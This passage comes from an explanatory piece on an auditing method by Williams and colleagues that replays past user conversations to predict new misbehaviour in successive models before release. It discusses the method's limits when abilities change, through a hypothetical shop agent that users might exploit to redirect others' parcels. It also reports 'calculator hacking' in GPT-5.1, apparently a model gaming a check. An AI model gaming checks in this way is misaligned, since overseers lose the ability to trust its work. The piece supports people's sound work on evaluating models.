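New abilities can remove that connection. Suppose the shop's next agent can also change a customer's delivery address. Few customers will have asked the old agent to do this, and those who did will have stopped when it said it couldn't. Once word spreads, some people may try to redirect other customers' parcels, and replaying any number of refund requests wouldn't show how the agent responds to these attempts. The same problem arises when users give a more capable model harder tasks or a new tool attracts a different kind of user. Williams and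 colleagues tested their method only on successive models in one series, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that it would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The researchers know of one new kind of misbehaviour from this period, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Their audit would have revealed it before the release, but they ran the audit afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted no new kinds of misbehaviour, and an audit of real conversations found none. The method has therefore not yet discovered a new fault in a model before its users did.
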